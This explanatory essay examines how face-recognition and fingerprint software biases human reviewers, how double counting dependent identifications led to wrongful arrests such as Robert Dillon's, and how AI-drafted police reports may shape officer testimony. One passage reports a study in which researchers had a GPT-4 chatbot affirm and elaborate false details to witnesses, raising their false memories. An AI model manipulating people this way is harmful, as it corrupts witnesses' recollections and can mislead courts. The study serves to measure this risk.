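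The ranking may have caused these errors, but so may the similarity between the prints. The researchers had moved only the matching print, so the wrong prints near the top were also the ones the program had scored as most similar to the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made such errors even when the true match was lower on the same list. That doesn't show which caused the errors, since a close lookalike can fool an examiner whether or not the true match is further down.

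Their second experiment is a better test, because they shuffled some of the lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. Examiners made 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top of the list. On the ten-candidate lists, false identifications were more likely when the order had been shuffled, which is hard to explain by similarity alone. But the ten-candidate lists produced only 16 false identifications, too few to test whether the errors still clustered near the top in the shuffled lists alone. Shuffling had no clear effect on the longer lists.

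In a third experiment the researchers altered both positions and scores. This time the position of the matching print made no significant difference to how long examiners spent on it or how often they missed it, although they spent longer on matching prints with higher scores. There is therefore fairly good evidence that a computer's ranking directs experts' attention, but only suggestive evidence that it causes false identifications. The risk of these could be greater in real searches, because the study's database held only about 3,000 people's prints and would have contained few close lookalikes.

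Giving the top candidate more time can also be sensible, because in ordinary casework most of the matches a search finds are at the top of the list. On this evidence, Dror and Wertheim did not recommend shuffling lists, because the ranking might help examiners as well as bias them.

### Random scores and random backgrounds

Stewart and Kukucka studied face searches with 149 American adults recruited online. Participants compared a surveillance image of a criminal suspect with three candidates whom a program had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes the researchers had chosen from the internet. All were presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

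In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each a piece of background information: he had convictions for similar crimes, he was already in prison when the crime happened, or he had served in the military. Participants rated how similar each face was to the suspect's, from 1 to 7, and then picked one of the men or nobody.

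| Randomly assigned information | Average similarity rating | Share of picks |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Military service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked but had no visible effect on whom people picked. Leaving out people who picked nobody, the three men received 38, 35 and 37 of the 110 picks. This is odd, because people would normally pick the face they find most similar. With so few picks, the experiment could have missed a shift of several percentage points.

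The background information had the opposite pattern, with only a marginal effect on the similarity ratings overall, but the man with the convictions received about half of the 84 picks. Some of this may have been reasonable, since the researchers asked who had committed the crime, and a man recently paroled for similar robberies is more likely to be the robber than a random veteran. But his record is not evidence of whether the two faces match, and participants also rated his face as more similar than the veteran's.

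Race could explain the difference between the tasks, so the results don't show that words influence people more than numbers. Every face in the score task was white and every face in the background task was Black, while 69 percent of the participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and difficult judgements are easier to bias.

The participants may also have paid little attention. About a quarter of the picks in the background task went to a man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison. Only 21 people made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had read. Stewart and Kukucka think inattention weakened the effects, and that real searches would produce stronger ones because they return more candidates and closer lookalikes. None of their lists included the true culprit, so they could not measure how often a misleading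 score makes people miss him.

None of the participants was a professional examiner, but many police users of face recognition aren't either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Some studies have found that professional face examiners are more cautious than novices about declaring a match, but context can still influence trained examiners. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

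### When the program makes people more accurate

Real programs are often right, so unlike random scores, they can help people as well as mislead them. Several researchers have measured this benefit with a simpler task than a database search, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport officer does.

In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock had members of the British public judge 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with a program's answer on the screen. The program had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers.

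| Program's answers | Program alone | People alone | People with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Same or different, plus a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Same or different | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Same or different, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
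| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| Same or different | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Same or different, accuracy not disclosed | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Accurate programs improved people's performance by about 7 to 10 percentage points, while control groups without a program did not improve. The nearly useless program did not measurably reduce performance, even among people who didn't know how unreliable it was, so they were evidently not following its answers blindly.

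But people helped by an accurate program never did as well on average as the program alone. In the first experiment, the average person made about 21 mistakes in 84 pairs without help and 14 with the program's help. The program alone made two, so giving a person the final say would have added about twelve mistakes.

Giving people the final say might still be worthwhile if they caught the program's worst errors. Carragher and Hancock tested this with a program made to err only on pairs that about nine in ten people had judged correctly without help. People's accuracy on those pairs fell below what it had been without the program, even though they should have corrected the errors easily and beaten the program. Accuracy fell further on pairs that were hard to begin with.

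*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) used a program that made real mistakes on about 7 percent of face pairs. In the first experiment, with 94 participants in Germany, the program's answers raised the odds of a correct judgement by about a third. For a typical pair, this raised the chance of a correct judgement only from roughly 92 to 94 percent, partly because the faces were easy to compare. The gain appeared when participants believed the program was 95 percent accurate or knew nothing about its accuracy. When they believed it was 70 percent accurate, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

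Participants did 19 percentage points worse when the program was wrong than when it was right. Not all of this was due to bad advice, since a pair that confuses a program may also confuse people. Carragher and Hancock isolated the effect of the advice better by using the same pairs with and without the program. In their first experiment, a wrong answer from the program lowered accuracy by about 5 points on photographs of the same person and 15 points on photographs of different people. Those figures come from only four pairs, but mistaking two different people for the same person is the kind of error that could get someone like Dunn arrested.

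### Why people fall short of the program

People overruled many of the program's correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. To do better than the program, they would have to know when to disagree with it, and they seldom have much information to help them decide. If a person is right 75 percent of the time, a program is right 97.6 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the program will be right in about 93 percent of their disagreements. The person would make far fewer mistakes by always following the program, but would never catch its mistakes.

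People's errors are related to the program's, which makes the reviewer's task harder. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to struggle with the same pairs that the program scored close to its threshold, especially when both photographs showed the same person. People also judge their own ability poorly. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between participants' estimated and actual accuracy.

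Mueller and colleagues used a program that made no mistakes on their 160 pairs, and truthfully told participants that it had been over 99.9 percent accurate on earlier ones. Participants improved moderately, but none reached 100 percent accuracy, because they kept overruling the program. Their stated trust in AI was unrelated to how much the program helped them.

In the third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 26 of 75 people were more accurate than the program when they saw only its yes-or-no answer. This is weak evidence that people and the program work well together, because 30 of 94 people in the first experiment were more accurate than the program without its help.

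A program's good record can also make its later errors more dangerous. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants first saw only correct answers from a program and received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the program more, and made more errors when it started giving wrong answers. Its answers influenced them even when the researchers told them to ignore the program.

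### Seeing a score instead of yes or no

A similarity score could help a reviewer decide when to doubt the program, since a score just above the threshold is a weaker reason to declare a match than one far above it. Evidence on whether people use scores this way is mixed.

In their experiments, Mueller and colleagues showed one group the program's score and another group only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount. The group that saw scores changed their minds less when the score was close to the threshold, while the other group became equally confident about every pair and leaned more towards answering "match".

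The yes-or-no answers do not seem to have caused that lean towards "match", since nine in ten of the pairs really were matches and a further 111 people who never saw the program leaned that way about as much. The scores seem to have reduced a tendency that people would have had anyway. With scores, the lean was smaller even in judgements that participants made before seeing the program's answer for that pair, which suggests that judging first does not fully prevent a program's earlier answers from influencing people.

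Carragher and Hancock found no significant benefit from showing people the score with the yes-or-no answer rather than the answer alone. Kokje and colleagues made the same comparison and found an average gain of 1.13 percentage points, all of it on pairs that the program had judged correctly. The scores did not help people notice when the program was wrong, even though most of its wrong answers had scores near the threshold, which indicated uncertainty. The scores did make people more certain of their decisions. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people weigh a score when they see it alone, but that adding it to a verdict makes the verdict seem more convincing.

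These results apply only partly to police searches. Most of these experiments used clear photographs, and the pairs were not the closest lookalikes among millions, so the programs and the people had an easier task than an officer with a blurred still from a shop camera. True matches are also much rarer in police searches. Most travellers carry their own passports, but at most one person on a list of twenty candidates is the person in the image. An officer who leans towards "match" because the program is usually right about passports would be wrong about nearly everyone on the list.

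## When does a person's check of a machine match count as separate evidence?

A person's confirmation of a machine match adds evidence only if that person would probably have rejected a wrong match. Knowing the machine's answer makes rejection less likely. Searching for a match also makes it less likely, because the wrong people a search returns are the ones who look most like the right one. Several people are suing US police over arrests that they allege rested on a face match and little independent evidence.

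### What a confirmation adds

The strength of a finding can be expressed as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a face-search program matches Dunn to the still of the drill thief and an officer confirms the match. The rival hypotheses are that Dunn is the thief and that he isn't. Then:

odds after both steps = prior odds × machine's likelihood ratio × officer's likelihood ratio, given the match

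The prior odds are the odds that Dunn was the thief before anyone ran the search. The machine's likelihood ratio is the chance that the program would match him if he were the thief, divided by the chance that it would match him if he weren't. The last term is:

P(officer confirms, if Dunn is the thief and the program matched him) / P(officer confirms, if Dunn is not the thief and the program matched him)

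The formula follows from a basic rule of probability, that the chance of two things both happening is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. It therefore holds whether or not the officer is independent of the program. But the last term has to describe how she performs on people the program has already matched, and her record on other faces may be much better.

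In an invented example, the odds that a machine match is right are 1 to 4, so of 100 such matches, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. The table shows how much a confirmation from each of four officers changes those odds.

| Officer | Right matches confirmed (of 20) | Wrong matches confirmed (of 80) | Officer's likelihood ratio | Chance that a confirmed match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 18 (90%) | 8 (10%) | 9 | 69% |
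| Somewhat swayed by the program | 18 (90%) | 20 (25%) | 3.6 | 47% |
| Strongly swayed by the program | 18 (90%) | 36 (45%) | 2 | 33% |
| Confirms everything | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 1 | 20% |

For the first officer, the odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. For the third, they become 2 to 4, or about 33 percent, so most of the matches she confirms are wrong. The second officer is closest to the experimental evidence, because her rise from 10 to 25 percent is about the size of the effect in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment.

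The program's influence weakens an officer's check mainly by leading her to confirm more wrong matches, because that rate has more room to rise. If she confirms 90 percent of right matches and 10 percent of wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 9. Raising the first rate to its maximum of 100 percent barely changes the ratio, but raising the second to 45 percent lowers it to 2.

Even the third officer's review can protect many innocent people. She rejects 44 of the 80 wrong matches, and without her all 80 people might have faced further investigation. But when she confirms a match, her confirmation may add little evidence that the match is correct.

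#### Why hiding the answer is not enough

An officer who never sees the program's answer can still share its errors, because the resemblance that misled the program can fool her too.

Suppose she wrongly confirms only 1 percent of pairs when the two people are ordinary strangers. A court that used this figure would give her confirmation a likelihood ratio of 90 and put the chance that Dunn is the thief at 96 percent. But if she wrongly confirms 10 percent of the lookalikes that a search returns, the ratio is 9 and the chance is 69 percent. She is equally honest and careful in both calculations, but the first uses an error rate from an easier task.

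A human reviewer's error rate may be higher than 10 percent. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites studies in which professional face examiners made errors about 30 percent of the time on simulated searches, even with clearer images than police usually have.

Each further check of the same face tends to be worth less than the one before. An innocent man whom both the program and the first officer have mistaken for the thief probably looks even more like the thief than most of the program's wrong matches do. A second officer who compares the same two pictures therefore starts with the mistakes that are hardest to spot.

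### Counting one finding twice

Double counting means treating two dependent findings as independent. In the example above, a judge who gives the strongly swayed officer the same ratio as an independent officer arrives at 69 percent instead of the correct 33 percent.

The mistake is far larger if the officer only repeats the program's result. Suppose the odds of 1 to 4 came from prior odds of 1 to 4,000 and a machine likelihood ratio of 1,000. The officer confirms everything, so her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. A judge who assumes that her confirmation is independent of the match and equally strong multiplies by 1,000 again. This raises the odds to 250 to 1 and the probability from 20 percent to 99.6 percent.

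The officer could still weigh the program's score together with her own comparison and report a single conclusion, which might be more accurate than either. The court would then have to treat her conclusion as replacing the match. A prosecutor who presents the match as one reason and the officer's conclusion as another counts the program's score twice.

Police can also count a match twice by using it to dismiss evidence that points the other way. If a man has an alibi, a detective should weigh it against the match and may reasonably end up doubting the alibi. But the detective counts the match twice if he first dismisses the alibi as worthless because the program matched the man, and then adds the match to the case against the man.

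Independent evidence can lose its independence when investigators share it. In a 2009 experiment by Charman and colleagues, mock investigators compared four suspects with a computer-made picture of the culprit. They thought the picture most resembled the suspect whom two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated, although the researchers had chosen that suspect at random. An officer who already knows that a witness picked Dunn may therefore think he looks more like the thief, and her confirmation would partly repeat what the witness said.

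### The rule that a match is only a lead

Many police departments have a rule that a face match is only an investigative lead. Officers may use it to decide whom to investigate, but they need other evidence before arresting anyone. The invented figures show why this makes sense even for a very good program. The match raised the odds from 1:4,000 to 1:4, which would greatly help a detective with no suspect, but it still left an 80 percent chance that the man was innocent.

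The rule's value depends on the other evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the civil liberties group filed in a Florida lawsuit, describes the Jacksonville Beach police's written policy. The policy calls face-search results "strictly investigative leads" and requires the agency to make its own identification. According to the ACLU, the policy does not specify what evidence officers must gather before seeking a warrant, how to build a photo line-up around a match or what to disclose to the judge. An officer could apparently satisfy the policy by looking at the two pictures and agreeing that they match.

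Something like this seems to have happened in 2019, when police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after an incorrect face match and an officer's visual confirmation. According to the ACLU, Parks was miles from the crime, had an alibi that police could have verified, and spent ten days in jail.

Detroit and Indiana go further and forbid an arrest based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. That is a better rule, because police can have two identifications and still lack independent evidence. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill limiting the use of face matches in arrest warrants. By the ACLU's count, at least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of face recognition altogether.

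### How a line-up can repeat the program's mistake

In a photo line-up, police show a witness a picture of the suspect among several *fillers*, who are people they know to be innocent. If the suspect came from a face search, a mistake can carry over in four steps:

1. The program searches millions of photographs and returns an innocent man who resembles the culprit.
2. Police choose fillers who resemble that man.
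3. Since nobody chose the fillers for their likeness to the culprit, they usually look less like the culprit than the innocent man does.
4. The witness, trying to remember the culprit, picks the closest face.

The ACLU argues that the witness's choice then "merely repeats" the match. How much it repeats the match depends on how strongly the lookalike stands out. In another invented example, the odds again start at 1 to 4. Witnesses pick the culprit half the time when he is among the six photographs, and half of them still pick somebody when he is absent.

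- If the innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, he receives a sixth of the mistaken picks, so about 8 percent of witnesses choose him. The likelihood ratio is 6, and an identification raises the probability from 20 to 60 percent.
- If he attracts half of the mistaken picks because of his resemblance, 25 percent of witnesses choose him. The ratio is 2, and the probability rises only to 33 percent.

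The ACLU's phrase would be exactly right only if witnesses picked the innocent lookalike as often as they would have picked the real culprit, which seems too strong as a general claim. A witness remembers a living person, perhaps seen from several angles and in better light, and so has information that the still lacks. Some witnesses will therefore see that the lookalike is the wrong man. But police will overestimate the line-up's value as evidence if they treat it as a fresh test that doesn't favour their suspect.

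### Three identifications of Robert Dillon

The lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Fort Myers, tried to persuade a girl to leave with him. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The following account of the investigation consists of allegations the ACLU makes on Dillon's behalf, not court findings.

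An officer photographed a computer screen showing the restaurant's security footage, in which the suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office put images of similar quality through a face search, and the lead investigator wrote in his notes that the images had "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the search had returned or how they had scored.

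The investigator called Dillon that afternoon. Dillon remembers him saying he was looking at Dillon's booking photograph and the footage and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon replied that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's photograph.

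By then a program, an investigator and a witness had all identified Dillon, and all three were wrong. The investigator had the program's answer before he compared the pictures. The witness, a manager, chose from a line-up that existed only because of the match. In the warrant application, the investigator told the judge that the manager had picked the same man whom the sergeant had identified through face recognition. This could have led the judge to count the resemblance twice. The figure of 93 percent might have had the same effect, since a judge who took it for the probability that Dillon was the culprit would have started with odds of about 13 to 1.

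The ACLU stresses that the manager did not witness the approach to the girl, but this matters less for identifying the man than for establishing what he did. The manager said he was a regular customer she had seen several times, so she should have been better able than most witnesses to recognise him. But she made her choice more than two months later, and after looking at the photographs one by one she saw all six together, which may have encouraged her to pick the face that looked most like him.

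#### Evidence that does not depend on the face

One can test whether a further finding is independent by imagining that the suspect is innocent but looks just like the culprit, and asking whether the finding would still point to him. A line-up identification easily could, but a record of his bank card paying for the culprit's meal almost certainly would not.

The police in Jacksonville Beach could have looked for this kind of evidence in several ways. The suspect did not order at the counter, so the ACLU thinks he probably used a phone or website, which could have left a name, a telephone number or payment details. It says the police never asked McDonald's for those details or sought location data from Dillon's phone.

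It also says that they left evidence against the match out of the warrant application. Licence plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This was weak evidence by itself, because he could have travelled in another car or avoided the cameras. The manager's remark about a regular customer was much stronger evidence.

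Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in a hundred of a restaurant's regulars lives over 300 miles away, while one in five of the wrong matches from a statewide database does. The distance then has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Even if an independent examiner had already raised the probability that the match was right to 69 percent, the distance would lower it to about 10 percent. One of the best reasons to doubt that Dillon was the man came from the witness who picked his photograph.

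### What the other lawsuits allege

The clearest ruling so far came in Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit, where the Kentucky judge ruled against arrests based on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from lawsuits for damages unless they violated clearly established law.

The judge was deciding whether to dismiss the suit. At that stage, a US court generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the judge has not found that the detective did what Osorio alleges. The detective denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department's policy allowed face matches only as leads.

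The word "uncorroborated" does not settle what counts as corroboration, and ID Tech's report does not describe a ruling on that question. Another officer could therefore argue that a match was corroborated because he had compared the faces himself or because a witness had picked the suspect from a line-up. US law also does not set a percentage for probable cause, and a court might decide that a weak, dependent confirmation was enough when added to a strong match.

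The judge also saw "good reason" in the ruling to think that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. A judge who reads only that a program and a witness both identified someone cannot tell that the first identification led to the second. To weigh each one properly, she has to know which came first and what each person had already seen.

Angela Lipps of Tennessee is suing over her July 2025 arrest, which police in Fargo, North Dakota, requested. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that she spent six months in jail. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a face match as probable cause without any corroborating evidence. If so, her case is simpler than Dillon's, because there was no second identification that a court could mistake for an independent one.

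A wrongful-arrest suit against the Reno police in Nevada raises the question of who is responsible when an officer gives a match too much weight. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) indicates that the department's liability may depend on how it trained its officers. An American city is liable for an officer's violation of constitutional rights only if the plaintiff connects the violation to the city's own policy or failure, which can include inadequate training. Dillon's suit similarly claims that the investigator's conduct was the predictable result of poor training, guidance and supervision.

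The Reno case also concerns police reliance on private security systems. When a match comes from outside a department, the arresting officer may know little about the image, the database or the other candidates, and so has less information for judging how far to trust the match. The investigator in Dillon's case allegedly had this problem even though his match came from another police agency.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

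By July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States due to police reliance on incorrect face matches. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrongly matched person from a photo line-up.

The true number is probably higher. Osorio is not among the people the ACLU names, and Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, has since reported that Jacksonville sheriff's officers arrested another innocent man, whom she calls Nick.

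Cases can also take years to become public. Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and the first public report appeared in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, was arrested at the request of Maryland police in June 2021, and her case was first reported in April 2026. A low count for the past two years may therefore mean only that reporters and lawyers have not yet found the cases.

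Some defendants may never learn that police used a program to identify them. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a police report can attribute software's identification to an officer's review of footage, or to his training and experience. The file the defence receives may be full of evidence that police gathered later, with no mention of the search that led them to the suspect.

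Other cases remain disputed. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used a poor photograph and a face search to identify Willie Allen Lynch as the seller in a fifty-dollar drug deal. The ACLU says the program had given the match a low confidence rating, but an analyst still sent officers Lynch's picture and criminal history and told them he was the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough information before trial to challenge it.

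Calculating a rate of wrongful arrests requires a complete count of them and the number of searches, or of arrests that followed searches. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1.5% of a thousand arrests made after face matches, but only 0.015% of a hundred thousand. Police can search on a large scale. In 2022, the Florida database that Jacksonville's police can search held over 38.5 million images, and at least 196 agencies had access to it.

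The cases cannot show how often line-ups repeat a program's mistakes, because a case gets onto the list only if police made an arrest. The ACLU says that in all of them, a program produced a match, a person confirmed it, and police made an arrest without meaningful independent corroboration. When a witness says that none of the six photographs shows the man, an innocent suspect usually isn't arrested and may never learn that a program picked him. To estimate the likelihood ratio of a line-up identification after a face match, researchers would need to know about those people too.

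## What happens to testimony when software writes the first account?

Some police officers now start a report by editing a draft that software has written from their body-camera recording. When an officer who did this testifies months later, she may be drawing on the software's account as well as her own memory. Research on memory makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because the main studies of these tools measured the speed and quality of reports rather than what officers remembered. It can also be impossible to tell afterwards which words the software wrote.

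### From recording to signed report

The best-known tool is Draft One, which the body-camera company Axon sells. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, most of whom work for Axon, describe how it works:

1. The officer uploads a body-camera recording and enters details such as the type of incident. The draft does not draw on these details.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into a transcript.
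3. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes a narrative from the transcript. It leaves bracketed prompts where it needs more information.
4. The officer edits the draft and must deal with every prompt before she can continue.
5. She signs with her full name and submits the report.

Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* includes a sample draft about a speeding stop. The draft contains a prompt for the officer to insert how she measured the speed. But the model wrote that the driver "acknowledged the infraction", which is an interpretation of something he said.

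Axon designed the prompts and the signature to reduce automation bias. They make an officer stop, but she can delete a prompt as easily as answer it. Axon also told one Colorado police department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

Draft One uses only the audio, so it misses anything the officer saw that nobody mentioned aloud. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that other tools use facts officers type in, their answers in a spoken interview, or video as well as audio.

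Background noise can end up in a draft. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television, and the draft described the officer turning into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) points out that this is the safest kind of error, because nobody would believe it. If a draft had a suspect reaching "into" his waistband instead of "toward" it, the error would be much harder to catch.

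### How a draft could become testimony

A police report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes how it influences decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a report can help decide a case without anyone questioning the officer who signed it.

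At trial, the officer usually has to testify from memory. She may read her report beforehand, and a lawyer may show it to her in court if she cannot remember something. The defence lawyer will look for differences between the report and her testimony, since these give jurors a reason to doubt her.

Suppose that one of the patrol officers who stopped Dunn told him, "You were in the shop on Saturday." Dunn said "yeah", meaning only that he was listening. The software wrote, "Dunn confirmed that he was in the shop on Saturday", and the officer signed the report at the end of her shift. Eight months later she rereads it and testifies that Dunn admitted being there. The argument that this could happen runs as follows:

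1. An officer's memory of an incident is incomplete, and another account of the incident can alter it.
2. A drafting tool shows her a full account before she has written her own.
3. She will overlook some of its errors, and may come to remember them as things that happened.
4. She relies on the signed report when she prepares to testify.
5. So her testimony may repeat the software's errors, while the court takes it for her own recollection.

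The anchoring experiments support the third premise because they show people's judgements move towards an answer they have already seen. But the argument doesn't depend on the officer's memory changing. She might remember nothing about Dunn's "yeah" and honestly trust a report she once signed as accurate.

Courts decide whether police had probable cause largely by reading an officer's description of the facts. Ferguson argues that AI-generated text is now replacing that description, and he calls the legal result "generative suspicion". "Replacing" overstates the change where officers edit the text carefully. It is harder to dismiss his practical questions about whether prosecutors must give the defence the software's prompts and logs, and how a lawyer can cross-examine an officer about a sentence the software wrote.

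#### The case for the drafts

Human memory is a poor standard for judging software-written reports. An officer who writes a report six hours after a stop will have forgotten much of the conversation, while the recording contains all of it, so the software's draft could easily be more complete than her account from memory. Officers have also long used templates and stock phrases, so their reports never came purely from memory. In a statement to Ars Technica, Axon stressed that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it.

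This reply is strongest for spoken words. If Dunn's exact words matter, anyone can play the recording, and the officer's memory adds little. The reply is much weaker for what she saw, such as where his hands were, because the software's only information about that is what people said aloud. Her signature makes her answerable for mistakes but doesn't help her notice them.

### False memories after a chatbot interview

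In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can change what witnesses report. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to the final memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned the place where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

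The second group answered the questions in a written survey. The third answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The fourth used a chatbot running on GPT-4, which commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to reinforce the false details, so when people accepted one, it told them they were right and elaborated on it.

| Group | False details reported straight afterwards | False details reported a week later |
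|---|---|---|
| No earlier questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Each percentage is the average share of the five false details in a group, not a share of people. People questioned by the chatbot that commented on answers made more than three times as many false reports as people who were not questioned. A week later they made less than twice as many, mainly because the people who had faced no misleading questions were making more mistakes than before.

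The comments seem to have mattered more than the chat format, since the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the GPT-4 chatbot replied that this did not match its records. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also found that people who had talked to the GPT-4 chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had been asked no questions. Part of this difference reflects the chatbot group having more false memories. Every false memory scored between 1 and 3 for confidence, but the group asked no questions averaged 0.475, so the average must have included zeros for details that people had not falsely remembered.

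This is an early result, and it applies only loosely to police reports. The researchers built the chatbot to mislead people and did not compare it with a human interviewer who gave the same encouragement. An officer reading a draft has experienced the incident and knows the draft may contain mistakes. The experiment is more relevant to tools that interview officers, especially if the software treats an uncertain answer as confirmed.

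### Are the drafts accurate, and do they save time?

In May 2026 Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, and five colleagues published *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report*. They asked 92 senior officers, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports, to rate 80 police reports without knowing that 20 of them began as text generated by Draft One. According to the ACLU, the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The reviewers did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI.

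The accuracy result is only suggestive. The reviewers rated five qualities, and if those ratings were unrelated and the tool made no difference, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of at least one result this strong. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recording. The coin-flip result is more worrying for anyone who relies on supervisors to catch software errors, because supervisors apparently cannot tell which reports need extra attention.

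In Axon's own study, 24 outside experts rated 59 reports of each kind without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated the Draft One reports higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. They did not rate accuracy. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a well-written report can still contain errors.

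Axon also counted "very active" words about suspects, such as "run" as opposed to "walk", and found fewer in the Draft One reports. Axon suggests that this wording may better respect the presumption of innocence. But if a suspect did run, a milder verb is inaccurate, and a word count cannot show which description was true.

The evidence on time is better. Adams, Barter and colleagues (*No Man's Hand*, 2024) randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to write reports with or without Draft One. Across 755 reports, officers with the tool were about 30 minutes faster on average, but a few extremely long reports made that estimate so imprecise that the true effect could have been anywhere from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower.

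With the longest 5 percent of reports excluded, officers using Draft One took about three minutes longer per report than the other officers, who averaged 47 minutes. The plausible range was from four minutes faster to ten minutes slower, which is hard to reconcile with the 22 minutes per report that Axon's users estimated they saved. The trial timed whole reports, including the forms that officers fill in for every person and piece of property, so the software may have shortened the writing without much affecting the total.

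Other places have had similar results. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial. An evaluation at Hertfordshire Constabulary in England found that a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

Most of the Manchester officers still thought the tool made them faster, according to Techdirt. They also described having to remove irrelevant material, correct wrong facts and add missing ones. Careful editing could be one reason they saved no time. If so, a department that does save a lot of time should ask whether its officers are still reading the drafts properly.

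### Why the first draft matters

Three records could exist of Dunn's roadside conversation: the recording, the software's first draft and the signed report. With all three, a defence lawyer can compare the draft with the recording to find the software's mistakes, then with the report to see what the officer changed and which mistakes remained.

Without the draft, the lawyer can still play the recording and show that Dunn's "yeah" was not a confession. But the jury cannot tell whether the officer lied, misremembered or overlooked a mistake by the software. A lie would cast doubt on all her testimony, while an overlooked mistake would mainly cast doubt on the sentences she left as the software wrote them, so keeping the draft can also protect an honest officer.

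The officer would leave a correct sentence unchanged, so an unchanged sentence doesn't prove that she reviewed the draft carelessly. The draft is most useful for checking where a statement came from when the report describes something only she could have seen. If the software's draft already included the statement that Dunn "reached into his jacket" and nobody mentioned it on the recording, the statement may have come from the software rather than from what she saw.

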